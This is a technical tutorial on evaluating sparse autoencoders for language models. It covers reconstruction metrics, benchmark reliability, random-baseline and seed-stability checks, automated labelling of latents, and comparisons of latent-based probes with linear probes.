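If you download an autoencoder, you can run the same comparison on the settings in the suite. For Gemma Scope 2, I would start with an L0 of 100 or 150, since an L0 of 10 is so low that many latents are likely to mix features.

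## Testing whether the autoencoder learned real structure

Tuning can find the best of several autoencoders, but even the best one may miss what the language model represents. Researchers have no list of the true features to check against, so they rely on indirect tests. On some of these tests, autoencoders built partly from random numbers score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

### Measures of reconstruction

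Explained variance is one minus the FVU. A few outliers can inflate it, and it weights each direction by its variance, whether or not the model uses that direction. It is also a poor guide to the code. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide autoencoder with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct activations perfectly by using a separate latent for each one, and you would learn nothing about the activations from it.

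The rise in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation does depend on what the model uses. Many papers convert this rise into a share of loss recovered:

$$\frac{H_{zero} - H_{recon}}{H_{zero} - H_{orig}}$$

Here $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal loss, $H_{recon}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_{zero}$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. In the earlier invented example, the residual-stream autoencoder recovered 97.5%, but the loss still rose by 0.2, which means the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability. The rise in loss is therefore more informative than the share recovered. However, it is an average over ordinary text, so it can hide a large error on rare tokens, such as the one where a chat model starts to refuse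 a request.

### The tests in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues combined eight tests into one suite and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. Two of the tests cover reconstruction and how well a written label predicts a latent's activity. These are the other six:

| Test | What it does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | Picks the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples of a concept, then trains a classifier on them | In a wide dictionary, some latents may fit a concept by chance |
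| Absorption | Looks for words where the main latent for a first letter fails to activate fully and others carry the letter | Covers one kind of failure, and only in spelling |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | Copies latent values from one name to another to change one fact and leave others alone | An edit with no effect can still get about half marks |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Trains a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, then zeroes the latents for the unwanted one | Uses only two datasets |
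| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Zeroes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse | Uses only two datasets |
| Unlearning | Suppresses latents linked to dangerous biology and checks that other knowledge survives | Gemma 2 2B knew enough for only one of the existing test sets |

A RAVEL edit might change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while leaving the language as French. The test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", learns which latents to copy from Tokyo's code into Paris's, and puts the decoded result back into the model. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, which averages to about 0.5, so a useful edit has to score higher than that.

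Reconstruction quality predicted the other scores poorly. At L0s below 100, Matryoshka autoencoders ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, but they did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and SCR at typical L0s.

Many of the tests are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed of the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two autoencoders tested once each need to differ by about $3.93s$ before you can be 95% confident that the difference is more than noise.

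| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Label quality | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP have worse problems than noise. When the tests zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data, SCR also ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests and found the 113-dataset version of sparse probing the most reliable. But even that version did a poor job of distinguishing four similar Matryoshka designs, and on several other tests the top-scoring design was different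 for each of three training seeds.

### Tests with known features

Artificial data makes indirect tests unnecessary because the experimenter chooses the features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four autoencoder designs with a width of 3,200 and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

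When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, yet still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had decoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 features. TopK has the same kind of encoder and decoder as BatchTopK, so its success suggests that the others failed because of how they were trained, not because the task was impossible. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves training less room to find other solutions.

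They also tried more realistic feature frequencies, with a few common features and many rare ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

This happens because the loss is an average over inputs. In this test, the most common features appear on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.0003%, with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between them. The most common tenth of the features therefore account for about 63% of all appearances, while the rarest half account for less than 1%. Missing that half would raise the autoencoder's squared error by less than 1% of the variance. Using latents to reconstruct common features slightly better reduces the loss much more than using them for rare features.

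This test is unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour, so interference is strong. In *SynthSAEBench*, the figure is about 0.15. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that packing a billion features into a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would give a similar value. Its standard data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average. Many of the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. For example, "dog" and "bird" could be siblings under "animal". The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because this is probably true of real autoencoders too.

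The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest feature. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974. Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so curved or otherwise nonlinear features can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the narrow width, which makes latents more likely to mix features.

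*SynthSAEBench* also shows that better reconstruction can come with worse latents. Matching Pursuit autoencoders find the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what remains. This slower encoder should cope better with interference, and it did explain the most variance, but it recovered features poorly. As the features became more crowded, its explained variance rose while its feature recovery fell, so it was learning to exploit the overlaps between features instead of separating them.

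The two papers differ on which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own training settings on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. They averaged the best cosine similarity for each true feature, while *SynthSAEBench* pairs each latent with a different feature and averages over the pairs. The different metrics and training settings probably explain much of the conflict. Until someone resolves it, neither ranking is a good reason to choose a design for a real model.

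### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that had only limited freedom to learn. If a test measures what an autoencoder has learned, full training should win easily. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change. The encoder trains as usual.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each can move as long as its cosine with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
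- The frozen encoder has random encoder rows, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

In the main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for label quality against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline scores come from more than one baseline, and the table shows each baseline separately for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

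| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well at probing, but at editing it barely beat making no edit. The soft-frozen decoder matched full training at editing, but its probing score with one latent was only slightly above 0.65. Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 at the same layer by probing single coordinates of the residual stream, without an autoencoder. No baseline came close to full training on every test.

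Korznikov and colleagues also ran three seeds for each version, across three layers in two models. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on editing. Full training therefore usually beats a partly random autoencoder, but often by less than you would expect. The probing gap of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin found necessary for a reliable difference on the five-dataset test, so a more precise test might separate the two more clearly.

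The baselines are less random than they sound. Any decoder direction of the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

satisfies the soft-frozen rule, where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction of length 1 at right angles to it. If training points $u$ along a feature, the latent has a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. The best match among 73,728 purely random directions, the width used here, would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying inside any of the allowed cones is below $10^{-315}$, but a latent doesn't need to line up that closely to be useful for editing. When they narrowed the cones by raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. That leaves a cosine of about 0.31 available for the feature, still well above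 chance.

Both decoder baselines have an encoder that trains freely. Probing and label tests depend only on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines, so these baselines unsurprisingly do well on them. Freezing the encoder is a stricter check for those two tests, and it lowered performance more. Only about 30% of the latents in the frozen-encoder baseline had a label score above 0.7.

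A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's features. But two autoencoders with similar scores may still differ in quality, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgement of sparse autoencoders. Clearly beating all three baselines would be better evidence for a new design.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

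Another control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token) and randomised the rest. They also used the models as they were before training.

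For the largest model, label scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and measures such as explained variance were often similar too. The gap was wider in the small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that they could use label scores to tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Heap and colleagues included a control in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared. Label scores then fell to near chance, so the labelling method doesn't give every latent a good score. Unlike this control, the random transformers have a consistent vector for each token. A random network can pass on much of that information, and an autoencoder can then learn a latent for a single word, which is easy to label. Such a latent may describe the activations correctly without reflecting anything the model learned in training.

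One measure did show a difference. Take the strongest examples of a latent, and let $q_t$ be the share of its total activity that falls on token $t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

is 0 if the latent is active on only one token and 3 if it is equally active on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as you would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models it tended to stay low. High entropy isn't enough by itself, because the control with changing vectors had high entropy too. A latent with both high entropy and an accurate label is better evidence of something the model learned than one that recognises a single word.

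### Differences between random seeds

If an autoencoder has found the model's own features, retraining it from a different random start should find most of them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order. They matched latents between the two autoencoders in each pair with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. A latent counted as shared only if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

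Two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Overlap decreased with wider autoencoders and higher values of $k$, and increased with longer training. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK autoencoders.

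A latent with a good label may not appear again when the autoencoder is retrained. In the Pythia model, one latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a label score of 0.87. The latent matched to it in the second run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside words. Anyone who had trained only the second autoencoder might have missed the citation pattern.

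Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will find the same latents as their data grows if training reaches the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The differences between seeds suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice. Paulo and Belrose attribute these differences to the loss, which has many local minima where training can settle.

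Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents change between training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often a latent from one run had a match in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none.

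Removing stable latents hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to offset how rarely unstable latents activate. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

The unstable latents still had structure as a group. Their decoder directions covered a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable latents, and that part was much the same in every run. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same flat map using differently rotated axes. For the unstable latents, the space they cover together may be a real property of the model even if no single direction is.

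Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from many runs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder and had more stable latents. This method is worth considering if you need a reliable set of latents and have the compute for several runs.

Stability across seeds can't prove that a latent is correct, because every run minimises the same loss. If mixing two features in one latent lowers the loss, as it does when L0 is too low, runs with different seeds can all learn the same mixed latent. A latent's failure to reappear in other runs is a clearer sign of a problem.

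### A short protocol

These four checks require two extra training runs, which take about six hours on the A100 setup described earlier if all the runs use the same activations.

1. Measure reconstruction on content tokens only, without special tokens or massive activations, and report both the explained variance and the rise in the model's loss. For the loss, keep the original activations at the tokens you left out.
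2. Train a random baseline with the same data and settings. A frozen encoder is the better choice if you care about when latents activate, and a frozen decoder if you plan to use their directions. If you downloaded the autoencoder and can't train a baseline, compare it with single coordinates of the activation.
3. Train a second seed and match the latents. Report the share that reappear with a cosine of at least 0.7, and check every latent that you intend to name in your results.
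4. Run one test on the intended task, with examples that played no part in choosing the latents. Include the random baseline and the simplest method that could do the same job, and repeat the test with several seeds to see whether the differences are larger than the noise.

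## Labelling what each latent responds to

Training an autoencoder doesn't produce labels for its latents. To learn what latent 50,817 responds to, someone has to read text that activates it and guess what the examples have in common. At five minutes per latent, labelling 131,000 of them would take one person more than five years of full-time work, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels, a method called automated interpretation.

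### From examples to a label

Much later work builds on the open-source pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). The pipeline has four steps.

1. Run the model and its autoencoder on 10 million tokens of text, and record where each latent activates and how strongly.
2. For each latent, pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens that activate it, mark the activating tokens and list their strengths.
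3. Ask a language model (here Llama 3.1 70B) for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give the description to a language model along with new excerpts, and test whether it can tell which ones activate the latent.

In step 2, Smith and colleagues also included random excerpts that don't activate the latent, which helps rule out patterns common to all text.

A label is only as good as the sample it is based on. In a 131,000-latent autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of latents activated no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% never activated. Excerpts of 32 tokens also hide any pattern that depends on text much earlier in the document. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the pipeline now sets aside latents whose stronger activations fall on 20 or fewer different tokens. A list of those tokens is usually enough to label such a latent, so a language model is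 hardly needed.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

The excerpts that activate a latent most strongly tend to look alike, so a label based only on them can be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues used only such excerpts for one latent and got a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and "Buffy", the television character. The narrow label identified activating text with 74% accuracy, and a broader label that covered these words reached 93%.

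Sometimes the strongest examples produce the better label. For another latent, they gave a label about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate, while random examples from the whole range gave a vague label about prepositions, articles and possession that was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing. It therefore makes sense to write one label from each kind of sample and keep whichever is more accurate on new text. That test has to include weak activations as well as strong ones, or the narrow label will score higher only because the test leaves out the activations it doesn't fit. Paulo and colleagues took ten test excerpts from each tenth of the activation range.

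### Scoring a label

OpenAI researchers introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to test labels for neurons. A language model reads a label and predicts how active the neuron is on each token of a text. For example, it might read the label "Italian cities" and predict the neuron's activity on each token of "The Roman fleet left Naples". The score is the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's actual activity.

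| | The | Roman | fleet | left | Naples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The means are 2.4 and 2. Multiplying the paired deviations from these means and adding the products gives 56, and the sums of squared deviations are 51.2 and 80. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{56}{\sqrt{51.2 \times 80}} = 0.875$$

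The label scores well even though it misses "Roman". Correlation ignores scale, so predicting 10 instead of 8 for "Naples" costs nothing.

Simulation is expensive because the scoring model must make a prediction for every token. In detection, the model only judges whether each whole excerpt fits the label. Fuzzing marks some tokens in each excerpt, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring labels for 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

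They preferred to use several scores together. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69 against 0.59 for detection, but with only 81 labels that gap could be chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a label without changing its meaning often changed its fuzzing score, while detection scores stayed fairly stable, so detection is the safer choice if you use only one score.

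But no score is very reliable for a single latent. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the process with different random draws of examples and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. For detection, the share was only 18% in Pythia-160M and 7% in Apertus-8B. The ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another barely more than they would by chance. If the errors are independent, averaging ten draws would raise the 18% to about 68%. The average score over a whole autoencoder was much steadier, but a high average isn't evidence of learned structure, since randomised transformers can also get high label scores.

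### False positives and false negatives

If you treat a latent as a detector for the concept in its label, a false positive is text that activates the latent but doesn't fit the label, and a false negative is text that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent. Here is an invented detection result for 100 excerpts of each kind.

| | Fits the label | Doesn't fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent active | 70 | 30 |
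| Latent inactive | 1 | 99 |

The label is right on 169 of the 200 excerpts, an accuracy of 84.5%. But most latents are active on less than 0.1% of text. If this one is active on 1,000 of a million excerpts, then at the rates in this test, about 700 of those fit the label, and so do 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990. The latent therefore activates on only 700 of the 10,690 excerpts that fit, or 6.5%. Some of the 9,990 could be mistakes by the scoring model, but a test with 100 random inactive excerpts can't show how many. Measuring false negatives requires searching for text that contains the concept.

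In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of label error while testing latents on 113 classification datasets. One latent identified examples about Italy with an AUC of 0.989. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed a nearly perfect detector. The label may have come from sampled excerpts that were mostly lists of Italian authors.

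Another latent had the label "mentions of living rooms", and it identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and didn't activate on the French one. The label accurately described the text that activated the latent, but "living rooms, in English" would have been better.

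Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test for false negatives that doesn't use a label. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of those texts that also activated it. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 tested latents with a label score of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating excerpts, so poor imitation doesn't explain the failures.

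The true share of insensitive latents could be higher than these figures. Tian and colleagues had to leave out about four-fifths of the latents they sampled, because they were too rare or didn't activate on shortened excerpts. The test would probably also miss the living-room problem, because a model imitating English excerpts writes more English. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders became wider, as you would expect if absorption is part of the cause.

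### Weighting scores by frequency

Papers often report the average label score over all latents, but a high average can hide poor scores on the latents that matter most. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case, an autoencoder with 65,536 latents for activations with 4,096 numbers. Of these latents, 61,440 each respond to one pair of words, such as "prime minister", and have perfect labels. The remaining 4,096 are unreadable, but they are active on every token and together reconstruct the whole activation.

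If the readable latents score 1 and the others 0, the ordinary average is 0.94. Smith and colleagues suggest also weighting each score $s_i$ by how often its latent is active, $p_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

If each two-word latent is active on one token in 100,000, the numerator is about 0.6 and the denominator about 4,097, so the weighted average is 0.00015. This is the score you would expect if you picked a random token and then one of the latents active on it, which is close to what someone reading a model's activations does. The frequent latents could still be meaningful despite a low weighted score, because a labelling model shown only short excerpts has little chance of recognising latents like the positional ones that Sun and Stolfo found.

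### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

A latent also affects what the model writes, and the words it makes more likely can be quite different from the text that activates it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a latent that activates on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely, as in "bidding war" or "trade war".

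They propose two ways to write output-based labels. The cheaper one is to treat the latent's decoder direction $d$ as if it were the final residual stream:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that converts the model's final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and LayerNorm rescales that activation just before this step. A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in $w$. This needs only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores everything the later layers do, and it worked less well for latents in early layers. An alternative method holds the latent at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, then finds the tokens whose scores change most.

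To test the labels, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified three latents one at a time and asked a language model which of the resulting sets of text matched a given label. Output-based labels did better on this test, while labels written from activating examples better predicted what would activate the latent. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

Input and output labels often differ. Among 100 latents whose labels passed both tests, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged the two labels similar for only 41%. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 29% of 215 latents had equivalent input and output meanings, 64% had different but related ones, and 7% had no clear connection. One latent responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such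 as "whilst".

You need an input-based label to detect a concept or explore a dataset, and an output-based one to steer the model. You need both to trace how a model reaches an answer. A latent with a poor input-based label may therefore still be worth keeping for steering. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model write words about reputation, although the text that activated it had no simple description.

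### Agents that test their own labels

Since 2025, several groups have built agents that write a label, make up text to test it, and revise it when the test fails. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B with a label about locks in multithreaded code. The agent confirmed that the latent activated on these locks in several programming languages, but not on "He turned the lock on the door". The agent also tested a unit in a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, that was labelled as detecting contractions with "n't". It found that the unit responded only to "can't", not to "won't" or "don't".

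The agent's labels were much better for writing new text that activated a latent. At layer 23 of Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose from 0.28 to 0.56. They were only slightly better for predicting activations on existing text, where the score rose from 0.64 to 0.67. Each figure comes from just ten latents.

Liu and colleagues score an input label on both kinds of error. $A$ is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent, $B$ is the share of near misses that don't, and the score is their harmonic mean:

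$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

A label that is too broad has a low $A$, and one that is too narrow tends to have a low $B$. Their agent scored 91%, compared with 78% for SAGE, but their agent had the advantage of using this score as feedback while it worked.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that a revised label beat the original for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This is weaker evidence than it looks because each original competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would still come first 80% of the time. The individual cases are more convincing. For example, one latent was originally labelled as responding to knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded to informal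 French.

These checks use a lot of text. Liu and colleagues' agent used about 758,000 tokens per latent, over 40 times as many as detection scoring. At that rate, 30 latents take about 23 million tokens, and all the latents in an autoencoder of width 65,536 take about 50 billion.

### A practical order of work

Labelling every latent is of little use unless you plan to publish a full catalogue. *Qwen-Scope* describes starting instead from examples of the behaviour you care about and looking for latents that distinguish them.

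1. Collect examples with and without the property from your own data, and rank latents by the difference in their average activation between the two groups. This favours latents with large values, so it's worth also dividing each difference by the latent's standard deviation. Keep the top 20 to 50.
2. Look these up on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores activating examples and automatic labels for many released autoencoders, including much of Gemma Scope. Its labels are a useful first guess. If your autoencoder isn't there, run the labelling pipeline on the shortlist alone.
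3. Read about 30 examples per latent yourself, including weak activations and examples from your own data that should activate it but don't. This is also the time to notice that a latent tracks an accident of the data. Smith and colleagues found that one of their best latents for separating harmless requests from harmful ones simply detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions.
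4. Write new text that fits the label and near misses that don't, and vary the language, format and wording. Correct the label if the latent fails on a whole category.
5. Set the latent to zero on text where it is active, then amplify it on neutral prompts, and compare the changes in the model's output with those from random latents of similar strength. If nothing changes, the latent may still work as a detector, but you have no evidence that the model uses it.

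## Detecting a known concept: autoencoders against linear probes

A latent that passes these checks can detect the concept in its label, but so can a linear probe. In most published comparisons the probe does at least as well, and in several results that favoured latents, their advantage shrank when researchers tried stronger probes.

### From one latent to k-sparse probing

A latent in a JumpReLU autoencoder, or in a BatchTopK one after training, is active when its encoder score passes a threshold. A linear probe also compares a score with a threshold, but it learns its weights from labelled examples of the concept, while a latent learns them from reconstructing unlabelled activations. If you have plenty of representative labels, a single latent is unlikely to beat the probe on similar text, because the probe could have learned the latent's weights if they were the best ones.

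K-sparse probing combines several latents. Kantamneni and colleagues do it as follows.

1. Encode the labelled examples and, for each latent, subtract its average activity on the negative examples from its average on the positive ones.
2. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences, ignoring the sign.
3. Fit a logistic regression on those latents alone.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. If $I$ is the set of chosen latents, the probe computes

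$$P(\text{concept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in I} \beta_i f_i)}}$$

and training adjusts $\beta_0$ and the $k$ weights $\beta_i$.

A little algebra shows what this probe gives up compared with an ordinary linear probe, often called a dense probe. If $e$ is the reconstruction error, the activation is $x = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i d_i + e$, so a dense probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

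The dense probe uses every active latent and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A $k$-sparse probe discards the reconstruction error and all but $k$ latents, which it can weight freely. Because it starts with less information, any advantage it has over the dense probe must come mostly from discarding information that would have misled the classifier.

A k-sparse probe uses only $k$ autoencoder latents, so it has far fewer values to fit than a dense probe on the model's activations. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 numbers, so a dense probe has 3,585 values to fit, while a k-sparse probe with $k = 16$ has 17. With 20 labelled examples, many dense probes separate the two classes perfectly, but most of them rely partly on coincidental patterns in those 20 texts. If a few latents track the concept, a probe limited to them should need fewer examples, tolerate more wrong labels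 and be more accurate on unfamiliar text.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline was on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball and whether one sentence followed from another. They mostly used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders, and the main results also held on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the latents with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

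With so many methods and settings, some probe built on latents will have the top test score on some datasets by luck. The researchers controlled for this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". They picked whichever of the five baselines had the best AUC on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. They repeated this with latent-based probes added to the options and compared the two results.

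With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. An extra option can lower test AUC because validation scores are noisy. A latent-based probe with a true AUC of 0.88 will sometimes score higher on a small validation set than a baseline with a true AUC of 0.90.

They had expected latents to lose when data was plentiful. The harder conditions were the real test.

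| Condition | What changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding latents |
| Unbalanced classes | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding latents |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets with translated text, altered names or harder examples | Logistic regression generalised better |

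The practitioner picked latents for as many as 40 datasets in some of these conditions, but using them didn't improve the average. Across eight autoencoder designs, from the ReLU autoencoders of 2023 to Matryoshka, probing scores rose slightly with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say they were excited at first by apparent wins for sparse autoencoders on very noisy datasets. Those wins came from comparing the best test scores, and they disappeared when the researchers chose the method using validation data.

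A commenter on their post made the fair objection that the set-up used the same layer for every task. If the model represents a concept cleanly at layer 12 but not at layer 20, even a perfect autoencoder at layer 20 has no single latent for it, while a dense probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues. A respondent agreed that this favours dense probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

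### Combining information across tokens

The tests above used only the activation at the last token, after the model has processed the whole text. But a threat in the second sentence of a long message may be only weakly represented in that activation. Max-pooling takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, so it captures a latent even if it was active on only one word.

Max-pooling was important to an early result in favour of latents, from Anthropic in 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests about biology. With max-pooling, latents matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on synthetic prompts. On prompts translated into other languages or encoded as base64, latents reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. But raw activations did slightly better on prompts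 written by people. The researchers had trained their autoencoders on extra biology text, and they asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Max-pooling raw activations is a weak alternative, because the highest value of a residual-stream coordinate means as little as the coordinate itself. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a probe that learns which tokens to read. For a text with activations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ it computes

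$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ measures the concept at that token. This attention-pooled probe has only these two vectors to learn and needs no autoencoder.

| Latents | Competing methods | Share of datasets where latents won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
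| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

Much of the latents' apparent advantage therefore came from using the whole text for the latents but not for the baselines. The counts behind these percentages are probably small, since all three match whole numbers of wins out of 46 datasets (one, nine and four), although the paper describes a sample of 60. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against attributing every disagreement between studies to pooling, since the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines.

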